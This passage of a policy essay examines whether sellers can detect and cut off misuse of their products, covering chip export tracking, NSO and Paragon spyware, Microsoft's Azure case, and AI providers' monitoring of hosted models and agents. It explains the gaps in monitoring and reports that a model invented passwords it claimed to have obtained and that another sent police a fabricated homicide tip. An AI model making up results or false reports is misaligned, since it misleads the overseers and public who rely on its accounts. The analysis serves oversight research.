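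Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is 0.5% of what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers. But the method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't track a server that is still in its box, which is how Company-1's servers allegedly travelled to China. It could have provided a warning later, because thousands of chips that should have been running in Southeast Asia would never have replied to a landmark there.

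### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Engineers have built a basic version of this check for Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The software can help honest companies keep track of their equipment, but because it is opt-in, a smuggler can leave it off without raising suspicion.

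The Chip Security Act would remove that choice for some exports. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exports of the advanced chips the Act covers. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to verify whether someone has diverted the chip. Signal delay is one option, but the department could instead choose periodic inspections or statements from companies.

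Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could remove the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the Super Micro allegations support the point, because relabelling a warehouse of dummy servers requires time and advance notice of the inspection.

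The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that the reaction of Nvidia's staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when a reporter asked it to confirm his account.

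Nvidia has firmly opposed a related idea, the remote shut-off or "kill switch", arguing in August 2025 that it would be a permanent weakness that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. The objection is serious because a stolen code could disable computers in hospitals or banks as easily as a smuggler's. It doesn't apply to a simple location check, which only reports where a chip is. But without a switch, the American government can learn that a chip is in China and still have no way to stop it working.

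By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to a vote but not yet law. In November it was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three export-control bills, with the text due within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

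### A chip in the right place with a user somewhere else

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips and installs them where it said it would. Inspectors find every serial number, and every chip replies promptly to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur. The company is genuine and has no hidden owners. It then rents the chips to a customer whose engineers log in from Beijing and train a model for military intelligence. The chips have not moved, but the customer gets the computing power it would have had by smuggling them, without the risk of handling hardware.

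The safeguard plans for exported supercomputers forbade remote use without the Commerce Department's permission. There is no general equivalent for AI chips. As of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, American export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. BIS can make limits on cloud customers a condition of a chip export licence. It has also warned Americans that they may need a licence to provide services for training AI models if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in countries under an American arms embargo. That rule depends on what the American provider knows, and customers with a prohibited purpose have a strong incentive not to disclose it.

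The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to regulate remote access to advanced chips when it threatens national security or foreign policy. Both the House and the Senate have versions of the bill, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026. Even with this authority, BIS would need information from the cloud companies to know who was using the chips.

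Compute audits are one way to track how much computing each customer uses. Twice a year, a cloud provider would report each customer's total, after checking its records of allocated chips against its bills. The total depends partly on utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieved. Where the provider can't measure utilisation, it can assume a standard figure or estimate it from the electricity the chips consumed. But if the provider assumes 40% and the customer achieves 60%, the report will miss a third of the computing.

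A customer can also evade a limit by dividing its work among providers. Suppose BIS allows each foreign customer 10²⁴ operations in six months, and one wants three times that. It can use 7.5 × 10²³ operations at each of four providers, and all four will truthfully report that it stayed below the limit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that providers share information about customers, as banks already do to detect fraud. The providers would again need to establish who the user is, since the same customer could be using four company names.

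## Surveillance software and cloud services that the seller can cut off

Unlike missile makers, companies that sell spyware or cloud computing usually stay connected to their customers through servers, updates or accounts. They can end the service if a customer breaks the terms, much as AI companies can ban an account. But they have to learn about the misuse first, and they often promise not to monitor what their customers do.

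### NSO and a family court case in London

Spyware is software that secretly takes data from someone's phone or computer. In 2020 a customer of the Israeli company NSO Group used the company's Pegasus spyware against people involved in a London court case about the children of the ruler of Dubai and his former wife, Princess Haya. The judgment *Re Al M (Fact-finding)* (McFarlane, 2021) records expert evidence that Pegasus had infected the phones of the princess and two of her lawyers. The princess's phone had sent 265 megabytes of data to a Pegasus server.

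NSO told the court that it licensed Pegasus only to government intelligence and law enforcement agencies, to fight serious crime and terrorism and protect public safety. Spying on the lawyers in a family case clearly served none of those purposes, so it would have been hard to argue that the contract allowed it.

The princess's solicitor, Baroness Shackleton, received two warnings on 5 August 2020. The first came from William Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates surveillance. He had been monitoring the phone of an activist concerned with the United Arab Emirates and saw it download data from servers he had linked to Pegasus. He looked for other victims in contact with the same servers and found an internet address belonging to Shackleton's firm. That evening a senior NSO manager rang Cherie Blair, a barrister who advised the company, and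 asked her to give Shackleton a similar warning.

NSO later wrote to the court that it had become aware of possible misuse on 4 August. It had received information pointing to the lawyers' phones but did not disclose the source. It also kept its methods of checking customers secret to avoid harming future investigations. It is therefore unclear whether NSO detected the misuse itself or acted on a tip.

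The attack was difficult to confirm. The court's first independent expert, a forensics firm, reported no sign of surveillance, then withdrew that finding after reading Marczak's evidence. The second, a Cambridge professor of computer security, also found no trace of Pegasus at first and agreed with Marczak only after learning what to look for. Most victims could not pay for such a second opinion.

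NSO immediately blocked its software from reaching the phones it had identified. It could not determine what had happened, but it worked on the assumption that the customer had broken the contract, and it ended all service on 7 December. A source quoted in Israel Hayom (2021) said NSO had shut down the customer's system within two hours. Both accounts could be true if NSO suspended the system first and ended service later, but NSO's letter to the court is the better evidence, and it says service stopped completely in December. McFarlane considered the termination commercially significant because such contracts are worth tens of millions of dollars.

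### What NSO could see

NSO has maintained that it doesn't know whom its customers target. The messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 devices, and its court filings describe NSO as much more closely involved. The Record quotes one filing that calls the customers' role "minimal": a customer enters the target's number and presses Install, and Pegasus does the rest. WhatsApp based this argument on testimony by NSO's own executives. But a company can automate installation without monitoring whom each customer targets.

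The program's source code might have helped to settle the question. In *WhatsApp v NSO Group* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California sanctioned NSO for failing to produce the code in a usable form. NSO had made some of it available, but only to Israeli citizens in Israel. It argued that WhatsApp could hire Israeli lawyers or ask the Israeli government for an export licence.

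The Dubai case provides some indirect evidence. NSO reported finding no sign of surveillance of the two lawyers before 7 July 2020, so it must have had some record of the customer's targets, even if it had to ask the customer for it. The record was apparently incomplete, because NSO could not find out when the surveillance of the princess began.

An NSO employee acknowledged under questioning that Princess Haya's was one of ten cases of abuse so severe that the company had cut off service, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NSO's own figures, summarised in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, show that it suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023, losing $57 million in revenue. In 2024 it opened three investigations. It dropped one customer and gave no result for another. It required the third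 to accept human rights training and monitoring of its activities, which suggests that NSO can monitor how a customer uses Pegasus if the customer has agreed to it.

Outsiders can't check these figures because NSO doesn't name the customers. Three investigations in a year could mean that misuse is rare or that NSO seldom hears of it. Civil society groups have accused spyware makers of joining diplomatic talks on spyware to improve their reputations, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

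### Paragon and the Italian intelligence services

Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, sells spyware called Graphite. Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence services both had contracts for it. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees them, published the main terms in its *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025).

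The contracts forbade the services from using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists, or to harm people solely on grounds such as religion, ethnicity or political opinion. They also ruled out targets from certain countries. The licence apparently did not allow the services to switch on a phone's microphone or camera, or to copy its photos. COPASIR had no detailed technical data on Graphite and did not establish whether the software lacked these functions, had them locked, or had them available but forbidden by the licence. If they were locked or merely forbidden, they were latent capabilities.

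An attacker could add someone to a WhatsApp group and send a PDF file, which infected the phone as soon as the phone generated a preview, without the owner touching anything. WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, fixed the vulnerability on 17 December, and warned the users it thought were affected on 31 January 2025. Seven of those users had Italian numbers. The press named several possible targets, including Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and two activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia.

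Paragon told COPASIR that it could not see whom its customers targeted or what they collected. According to COPASIR, every use of Graphite left traces in a database and an audit log, both of which the customer kept. The database held the material taken from phones, and Paragon had no access to it. The log recorded every operation and login, including Paragon's own maintenance work, and the customer could not erase it. COPASIR writes at one point that customers could delete the data in the database themselves, but later that they needed Paragon's help to do so. If the later passage is right, Paragon was more involved with the stored data than it suggested.

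Because the log existed, someone other than the seller could check how the customer had used the spyware. On 7 May 2025 committee members visited both services and searched the database and the log for Cancellato's number. They found neither the number nor any authorisation to spy on him, and concluded that the Italian services had not used Graphite against him. This is better evidence than a denial, though it depends on the log being as hard to alter as the committee believed. The search also covered only two of Paragon's customers, and Paragon's contracts did not exclude Italian numbers from targeting, so another government could have attacked his phone.

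In its public reply to the committee, summarised by Osservatorio Nessuno (2025), Paragon said it had offered to help determine whether anyone had used Graphite on Cancellato. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* reports that the Italian services did not accept the company's proposal to check their logs. Decode39 reports that Paragon's account angered the committee, which voted to reserve the right to declassify the transcript of the company's testimony.

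Accounts of how the contract ended also conflict. Newspapers reported on 6 February 2025 that Paragon had terminated it unilaterally. Six days later the government told parliament that nobody had terminated any contract. According to COPASIR, Paragon and the two services agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets, and a decision to end the contract followed.

The committee found that the services had targeted Casarini and Caccia, and it accepted that this was lawful. It also reported, without objecting, the explanation that the contract allowed the targeting because the services were interested in the men's possible links to irregular immigration, not in their human rights work. If that explanation is enough, the ban gives activists little protection, because a service can usually name another reason for its interest. The committee's dates are also puzzling, because it writes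 that the operation against the two men ended in May 2024 but that a government under-secretary authorised the use of Graphite in it that September.

Italian prosecutors opened their own investigation. Violante (2026) reports in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that by June 2026 the investigation had lasted more than a year and Paragon had not answered the requests prosecutors had sent to Israel.

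### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 August that its standard terms prohibited this type of use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations. The company was already under pressure because the Associated Press had published an investigation in February into the Israeli military's use of Azure, and some Microsoft employees had protested, as The New Arab notes.

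On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which Smith said supported elements of The Guardian's report.

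Such records can show that a customer is storing a great deal of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. No court or parliament checked the findings before the company acted. Microsoft itself had hired the law firm, and the firm's review was still going on.

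The measure applied only to certain subscriptions, and Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. It may also have come too late, since sources said in another Guardian report, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

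### Why sellers don't look

A spyware company that could see every customer's targets would hold the names of terrorism suspects, suspected spies and informers from many countries. A dishonest employee could sell that list, and a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal it. Governments therefore have good reason to buy from a company that cannot see how they use its software. The company also benefits, because it can say it didn't know how its customers used the software.

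Governments also invoke sovereignty, because their own laws and courts decide whom they may investigate and they don't want a foreign company to overrule them. In Italy, a senior prosecutor in Rome has to authorise the interception of live communications. COPASIR objected to WhatsApp's warnings to users because these can expose lawful operations. It proposed that a public institution check whether the surveillance was legal before a company warns anyone.

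This concern is reasonable where oversight works, but oversight often fails. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, interviewed victims in five European countries. Victims in Spain and Hungary could not get even basic information about the surveillance, because the authorities cited national security. In Poland, the anti-corruption agency had requested the use of Pegasus against Krzysztof Brejza while he was running an election campaign against the governing party. He says the agency obtained 85,000 of his messages and that state television broadcast altered versions of them. If WhatsApp needed a government's permission to warn such a person, it might have to ask the government that ordered the surveillance.

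The case against inspecting content is stronger for cloud services, which store data for all kinds of customers. If Microsoft's staff could open a customer's files whenever somebody made a serious allegation, they could open a hospital's patient records or a newspaper's correspondence with its sources. In the Israeli case, Microsoft's staff would have been listening to private calls by Palestinians whose privacy had already been invaded once. A seller can still learn something from billing records, but it will usually need other evidence to interpret them.

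Graphite's audit log is a possible compromise. The customer's activity stays secret from the seller, but an outside body can search a record that the customer can't erase. That body has to be independent and powerful enough to insist on an answer, and COPASIR noted that it lacks the powers of a full parliamentary inquiry. The body also has to know what to look for. COPASIR searched for people already named in the newspapers, so it would not have looked for a journalist who never received a warning. To find such cases, an inspector would have to go through all the targets.

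Outside investigators can lose a case by keeping their detection methods secret. In October 2025 a judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the order. An engineer at WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, testified that he had found 23 new accounts with features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware companies could use the information to avoid detection.

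Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that the judge refused to hold NSO in contempt in October 2026, finding that the evidence was not clear and convincing. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry about exposing security information. Marczak faced the same problem in London and kept one of his methods for recognising Pegasus out of open court, though the judge there could let an independent expert examine it in confidence. NSO has appealed against the original rulings on liability, damages and the ban, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

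### Whether the cut-offs stopped the misuse

A seller can end a service in seconds, but it usually takes much longer to decide to.

| What the seller cut off | Alarm | Cut-off | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus, for the phones in London | 4 August 2020 | 5 August 2020 | 1 |
| Pegasus, for the customer | 4 August 2020 | 7 December 2020 | 125 |
| Graphite, for new Italian targets | 31 January 2025 | 14 February 2025 | 14 |
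| Some Microsoft services | 6 August 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 50 |

The threat of losing Pegasus did not deter the customer in the Dubai case, and Microsoft's terms did not keep the Israeli unit from using Azure in the way The Guardian described. Such threats may still have deterred other customers.

NSO ended the Pegasus spying on the London phones, although it could not recover what the customer had already taken. It acted fast because it blocked a few phones first and investigated afterwards, when a mistaken block would have done the customer little harm. Microsoft first cut off services seven weeks after the newspaper article, which had already warned the customer. If the reports about the move are right, the cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself. A faster suspension might have stopped the move, but Microsoft would have had to act against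 a military customer on the basis of a newspaper report.

In Italy, WhatsApp stopped at least one kind of attack before Paragon or its customers acted. In December 2024 it fixed the vulnerability that the attack used, which blocked that route for every customer of Paragon's Graphite spyware, whether their surveillance was lawful or not. However, a spyware company can look for another vulnerability, and WhatsApp would then have to find that one too.

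Customers who lose one supplier can look for another. Cloud storage is easy to replace if the customer can copy its data in time. Spyware as good as Pegasus is harder to find, but several companies sell it. Intellexa sold a rival product called Predator. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to the company, though their sentences are suspended while they appeal. Italian agencies can also buy spyware from Italian companies. *Spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes a fake interior ministry app that promised asylum seekers news of their applications and gave access to their phones. An Italian company that supplies the police developed the app. There is no public evidence that the intelligence services replaced Graphite with this or any other product, or that the customer in the Dubai case found a substitute for Pegasus.

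Some limits can prevent misuse without anyone watching the customer. Israel Hayom's source said that after the London case NSO stopped all its other customers from targeting British numbers, and Paragon's contracts put some countries off limits. Software can enforce such a rule by checking a phone number's first digits, so the seller doesn't need to know whose number it is. But the rule would not protect someone in London who uses a foreign number. It would also do little for dissidents and journalists whose own government is the customer, since governments that buy spyware usually want to use it on phones in their own country.

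## How AI companies watch hosted models and agents

Paragon said it could not see whom its spyware customers targeted, and Microsoft's reviewers worked from business records without opening the Israeli military's files. A company that hosts an AI model can usually see more, because every request passes through its computers. But a popular service handles far more conversations than its staff could read, and much of the activity an investigator would want to see happens on somebody else's computer.

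Monitoring methods are also at an early stage. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and held workshops with practitioners for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They reported in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* that best practices, validated methods and common terms were "still nascent and scattered across the field". Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor deployed systems.

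### From sign-up to ban

Providers differ in the details, but the process generally has six steps:

1. *Identity and payment checks.* Someone who opens an account typically gives an email address or phone number and, for a paid plan, a payment card. The provider can also refuse whole countries, as OpenAI does with Russia. A valid card shows that somebody can pay, which is a long way from showing who will use the account.
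2. *Classifiers during use.* Classifiers score requests and answers as they pass through, and the provider blocks those with high scores or flags them for later. The classifiers have to be fast and cheap because they run on nearly everything, and they may see only the current conversation.
3. *Later analysis.* Other software goes back over stored activity and looks for patterns across many conversations or accounts. It can work on summaries or anonymised text to protect privacy. A line saying that an account spent the week scanning company networks may be enough to raise a question, and no employee has to read 4,000 requests to get it. The summary can also leave out the one detail that mattered.
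4. *Human investigation.* Staff read what they are allowed to read, look for linked accounts and compare the activity with outside information. They have to decide whether they are looking at a criminal or at somebody with an unusual job.
5. *Restriction or ban.* The provider can limit what an account may do, or close it. A banned user may come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos. The operators apparently meant to use those prompts with other companies' models.
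6. *Sharing of warnings.* The provider can tell the victims, the authorities and other companies. This matters because people who misuse AI often use several models, and a ban by one company doesn't affect their accounts elsewhere. Stein and colleagues caution that information about misuse can also teach other people how to do harm, so companies need to agree on who receives it.

A tip from a journalist or a victim can start an investigation at the fourth step, and some tips are about customers the software never flagged.

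### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The result is:

True flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95

False flags = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards. Only one conversation in a million is harmful (the base rate), so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces a huge number of false flags. At five minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about 8,300 hours to check them all, or more than four years of full-time work. Banning every flagged user would be quick, but it would punish people for over a thousand harmless conversations for every harmful one.

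Providers can add a second stage that looks only at what the first one flagged. It can be slower and more expensive because it has so much less to read. Say it recognises 90% of the truly harmful conversations and wrongly keeps 0.1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, this leaves:

True flags = 95 × 0.90 ≈ 86

False flags = 100,000 × 0.001 = 100

A reviewer can now check all the flagged conversations in about two days, and nearly half the flags are correct. But the system now misses 14 harmful conversations instead of five.

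The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two stages make independent errors. Classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to wrongly flag the same texts, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a lecturer's hacking exercise. If the second stage kept 10% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, 10,000 would remain, and the reviewer would again need months to check them.

Counting flags by account can help. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from a million accounts with 100 each, and ten accounts produced all the harmful ones, ten apiece. The provider uses only the first classifier and investigates accounts with at least three flags. All ten harmful accounts will almost certainly qualify. If false flags fall at random, about 150 harmless accounts will qualify too, a manageable number. In practice, false flags cluster on certain accounts. A professional security tester may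 set off the classifier every working day, which is one reason some providers approve such customers in advance. The three-flag threshold would also miss somebody who has a single harmful conversation and then leaves.

A real provider also doesn't know that 100 conversations were harmful. It could estimate the number by having people read a random sample, but if one conversation in a million is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any. The number of accounts a company has banned is therefore a poor guide to the share of misuse it catches.

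### Consumers, businesses, resellers and zero data retention

The monitoring described so far depends on the provider knowing whose conversation it is and being able to look at it again later. Whether the provider can do this depends on how the customer gets access. Stein and colleagues distinguish between the developer of a model, the host that runs it and the maker of the application through which people use it. OpenAI is all three for ChatGPT. But people who practised a language with Duolingo Max were using OpenAI's GPT-4 through Duolingo's app, and they dealt with Duolingo.

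| Type of customer | Whom the model's provider typically knows | What it can typically study later |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | The account holder, perhaps only by email address and card | Stored conversations, within its privacy terms |
| Business | The company, but not necessarily its staff or users | Whatever the contract lets it keep |
| Customer of a reseller | The reseller | What the reseller keeps and agrees to share |
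| Business with zero data retention | The company | Billing records, and any scores or counts it is allowed to keep |

A single business account can serve a very large number of people. If one pupil misuses a homework app, the model's provider may see only that the app's account sent a bad request. Closing the account would cut off every other pupil. It is usually better for the provider to ask the app's maker to find the user, but the maker may be a small firm with no staff to do this. The maker could help by attaching a different code to each person's requests, so that the provider could tell users apart without learning their names.

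When a cloud company hosts and resells a model that somebody else developed, it receives the requests, and the developer may never see them. Stein and colleagues note that users and application makers often expect privacy from the host as well, although a host might still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring. With several companies involved, each can reasonably believe that another is monitoring use.

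Zero data retention removes most of the third and fourth steps. The provider can still run a classifier on a request and block an answer, because the text has to be on its computers while the model processes it, but it doesn't keep the text afterwards. If the police later ask about something an account did, the investigator may find only how many requests it sent and when. Microsoft's reviewers had similarly limited information about the Israeli military's storage.

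There are still good reasons for zero data retention, as there are for protecting cloud customers' privacy. A thief can't steal text that the provider has deleted, and a court can't order the provider to hand it over. Providers generally offer zero data retention to businesses, not anonymous individuals, so they know more about these customers even though they can monitor them less. That tradeoff is sensible as long as the business keeps control of its account.

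As a compromise, the provider could delete the text but keep the classifier's scores, and still notice an account that set off 40 alarms in a week. It could also keep only the flagged text, but at the error rates above, nearly all of that text would be innocent.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented case of a provider catching misuse of an agent comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a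 handful of them.

People chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, at several per second.

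That volume seems to have helped Anthropic detect the attack. Many of the tasks looked legitimate in isolation, but Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This fits the third step of the process better than the second, though the company doesn't say which of its systems detected the attack. It also gives no start date, saying only that the group escaped notice for long enough to launch its campaign. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the agent had been operating or how many of the successful break-ins happened before it was detected.

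Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. In such an investigation, closing the first account warns the group while its other accounts are still unknown, but leaving it open may let the theft continue. Anthropic's staff used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data, which suggests that a much smaller provider, or one without similar records, would have struggled to do the same.

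Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. The group's own software tracked the attack and combined results from many sessions, and the scanning and password-cracking programs were mostly ordinary open-source tools. There is evidence that the group passed its access to some victims on to other teams, who wouldn't have needed Claude to keep using it. Anthropic's record was also unreliable, because the model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who relied on the transcript alone would have counted break-ins that never happened.

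Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and its report doesn't include technical evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution to China. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits when people read that its models are powerful and its staff are alert. But it also admitted that its own product had helped spies enter government agencies and large companies, and it had no obvious reason to invent that.

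After the case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection. Banning the group's accounts did not stop its method from spreading. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. The company found only one case of misuse involving its most capable families of models, Fable and Mythos. That case was distillation, which means using a model's output to train another. Anthropic says that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. These may well explain why it found only one case, but its count excludes any misuse it failed to notice.

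### Two influence operations in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one from Russia and one from Iran. Both hid behind people or institutions that looked independent.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used an invented person to run a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did their research in good faith. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators also posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry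 ban on people who support Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, which helped the investigators because the reports described work the operators had done elsewhere. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had been looking for a shortcut and "it helped get them caught". It is unclear from coverage of the case what first drew OpenAI's attention.

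A provider can't rely on users to document their own misconduct, and these reports were partly false. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it had to check their claims against press reports. In most cases OpenAI never saw them use its models to create campaign material, and much of what the research centre published appeared to be original work by its staff. A classifier that looked only for propaganda would therefore have found little.

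The Iranian accounts used ChatGPT more directly, polishing long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran that they offered to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The operation had therefore lasted about 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans, though it may not have used ChatGPT from the start. The Lima episode in the Russian operation came about five months before the announcement.

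OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm. It was a little more confident about the Russians, and pointed to links with an organisation that press reports have described as a successor to the influence network of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. In both cases it knew in detail what the accounts had typed but much less about who ran them. The Russian operators appeared to be in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't allow access, so its location check had not kept them out.

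The bans also did not remove the published material. Middle East Monitor, one of the outlets, took down the fake authors' pages, but posts by one of them were still on the community section of the American site Daily Kos when NPR reported on the case. OpenAI shared information with the authorities in both cases. Other operators evidently use similar methods. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had announced a ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The company has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years.

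### What changes with agents

When a person asks a chatbot for an article, the provider has the whole product in front of it. With an agent, the product is often a change in some other computer. A typical step goes like this:

1. The customer's software sends the model a task and a list of the tools it may use, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system.
2. The model sends back a request to use one of the tools, for example to delete certain files.
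3. The customer's software carries out the request, or refuses it, on computers that the customer controls.
4. The software sends the model some account of the result, and the model chooses its next step.

The provider sees the request in the second step and whatever the customer chooses to send back in the fourth, but it usually doesn't see the third. If an agent asks to delete 400 files, the provider may not know whether they were old backups or a rival's accounts, or whether they were deleted. Sometimes its only evidence is what the user says. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Only the energy company or somebody with one of the chargers could confirm that.

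Customers also choose the model's tools, so the same model can answer letters for one customer and move money for another. The provider may never have seen the second customer's payment system, but it still has to decide in advance what misuse would look like. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly where a system's abilities depend on its tools and surroundings. They add that most organisations don't systematically list how people could misuse their systems. This gap is serious for latent capabilities because connecting a new tool is one of the easiest ways to unlock one.

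The evidence is split among several parties. The model's provider has the requests, the application's maker may know who gave the instructions, the tool's operator has a record of what ran, and the victim sees the damage. None of them can reconstruct the event alone, and they may be in different countries and bound by confidentiality agreements. Sometimes the attacker has the most useful records. After attacks on South Korean banks, researchers found Claude Code session histories in directories the attacker had left open to the public, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by BleepingComputer.

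Developers can lose track of what even their own agents do. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through the force's online form. This happened during a test that Anthropic was running itself, with no customer's privacy to respect, yet detecting and reporting the false tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

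### When somebody else gets hold of the tool

Checks on a customer's identity lose much of their value if an outsider takes over the customer's access. Software usually proves which account it belongs to with an API key, a secret code sent with each request. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money for it, stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks and in that time compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation.

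For those three weeks the requests appeared to come from a genuine customer, whom a careful check at sign-up would rightly have approved. The provider's best chance of catching the misuse was to notice a change in behaviour, such as an account that had been used for customer emails suddenly being used to scan networks. That requires a record of what the account normally does, which a provider may not have if the customer has zero data retention. The response is easier than in most cases of misuse, because the provider can cancel the stolen key and give the real customer a new one.

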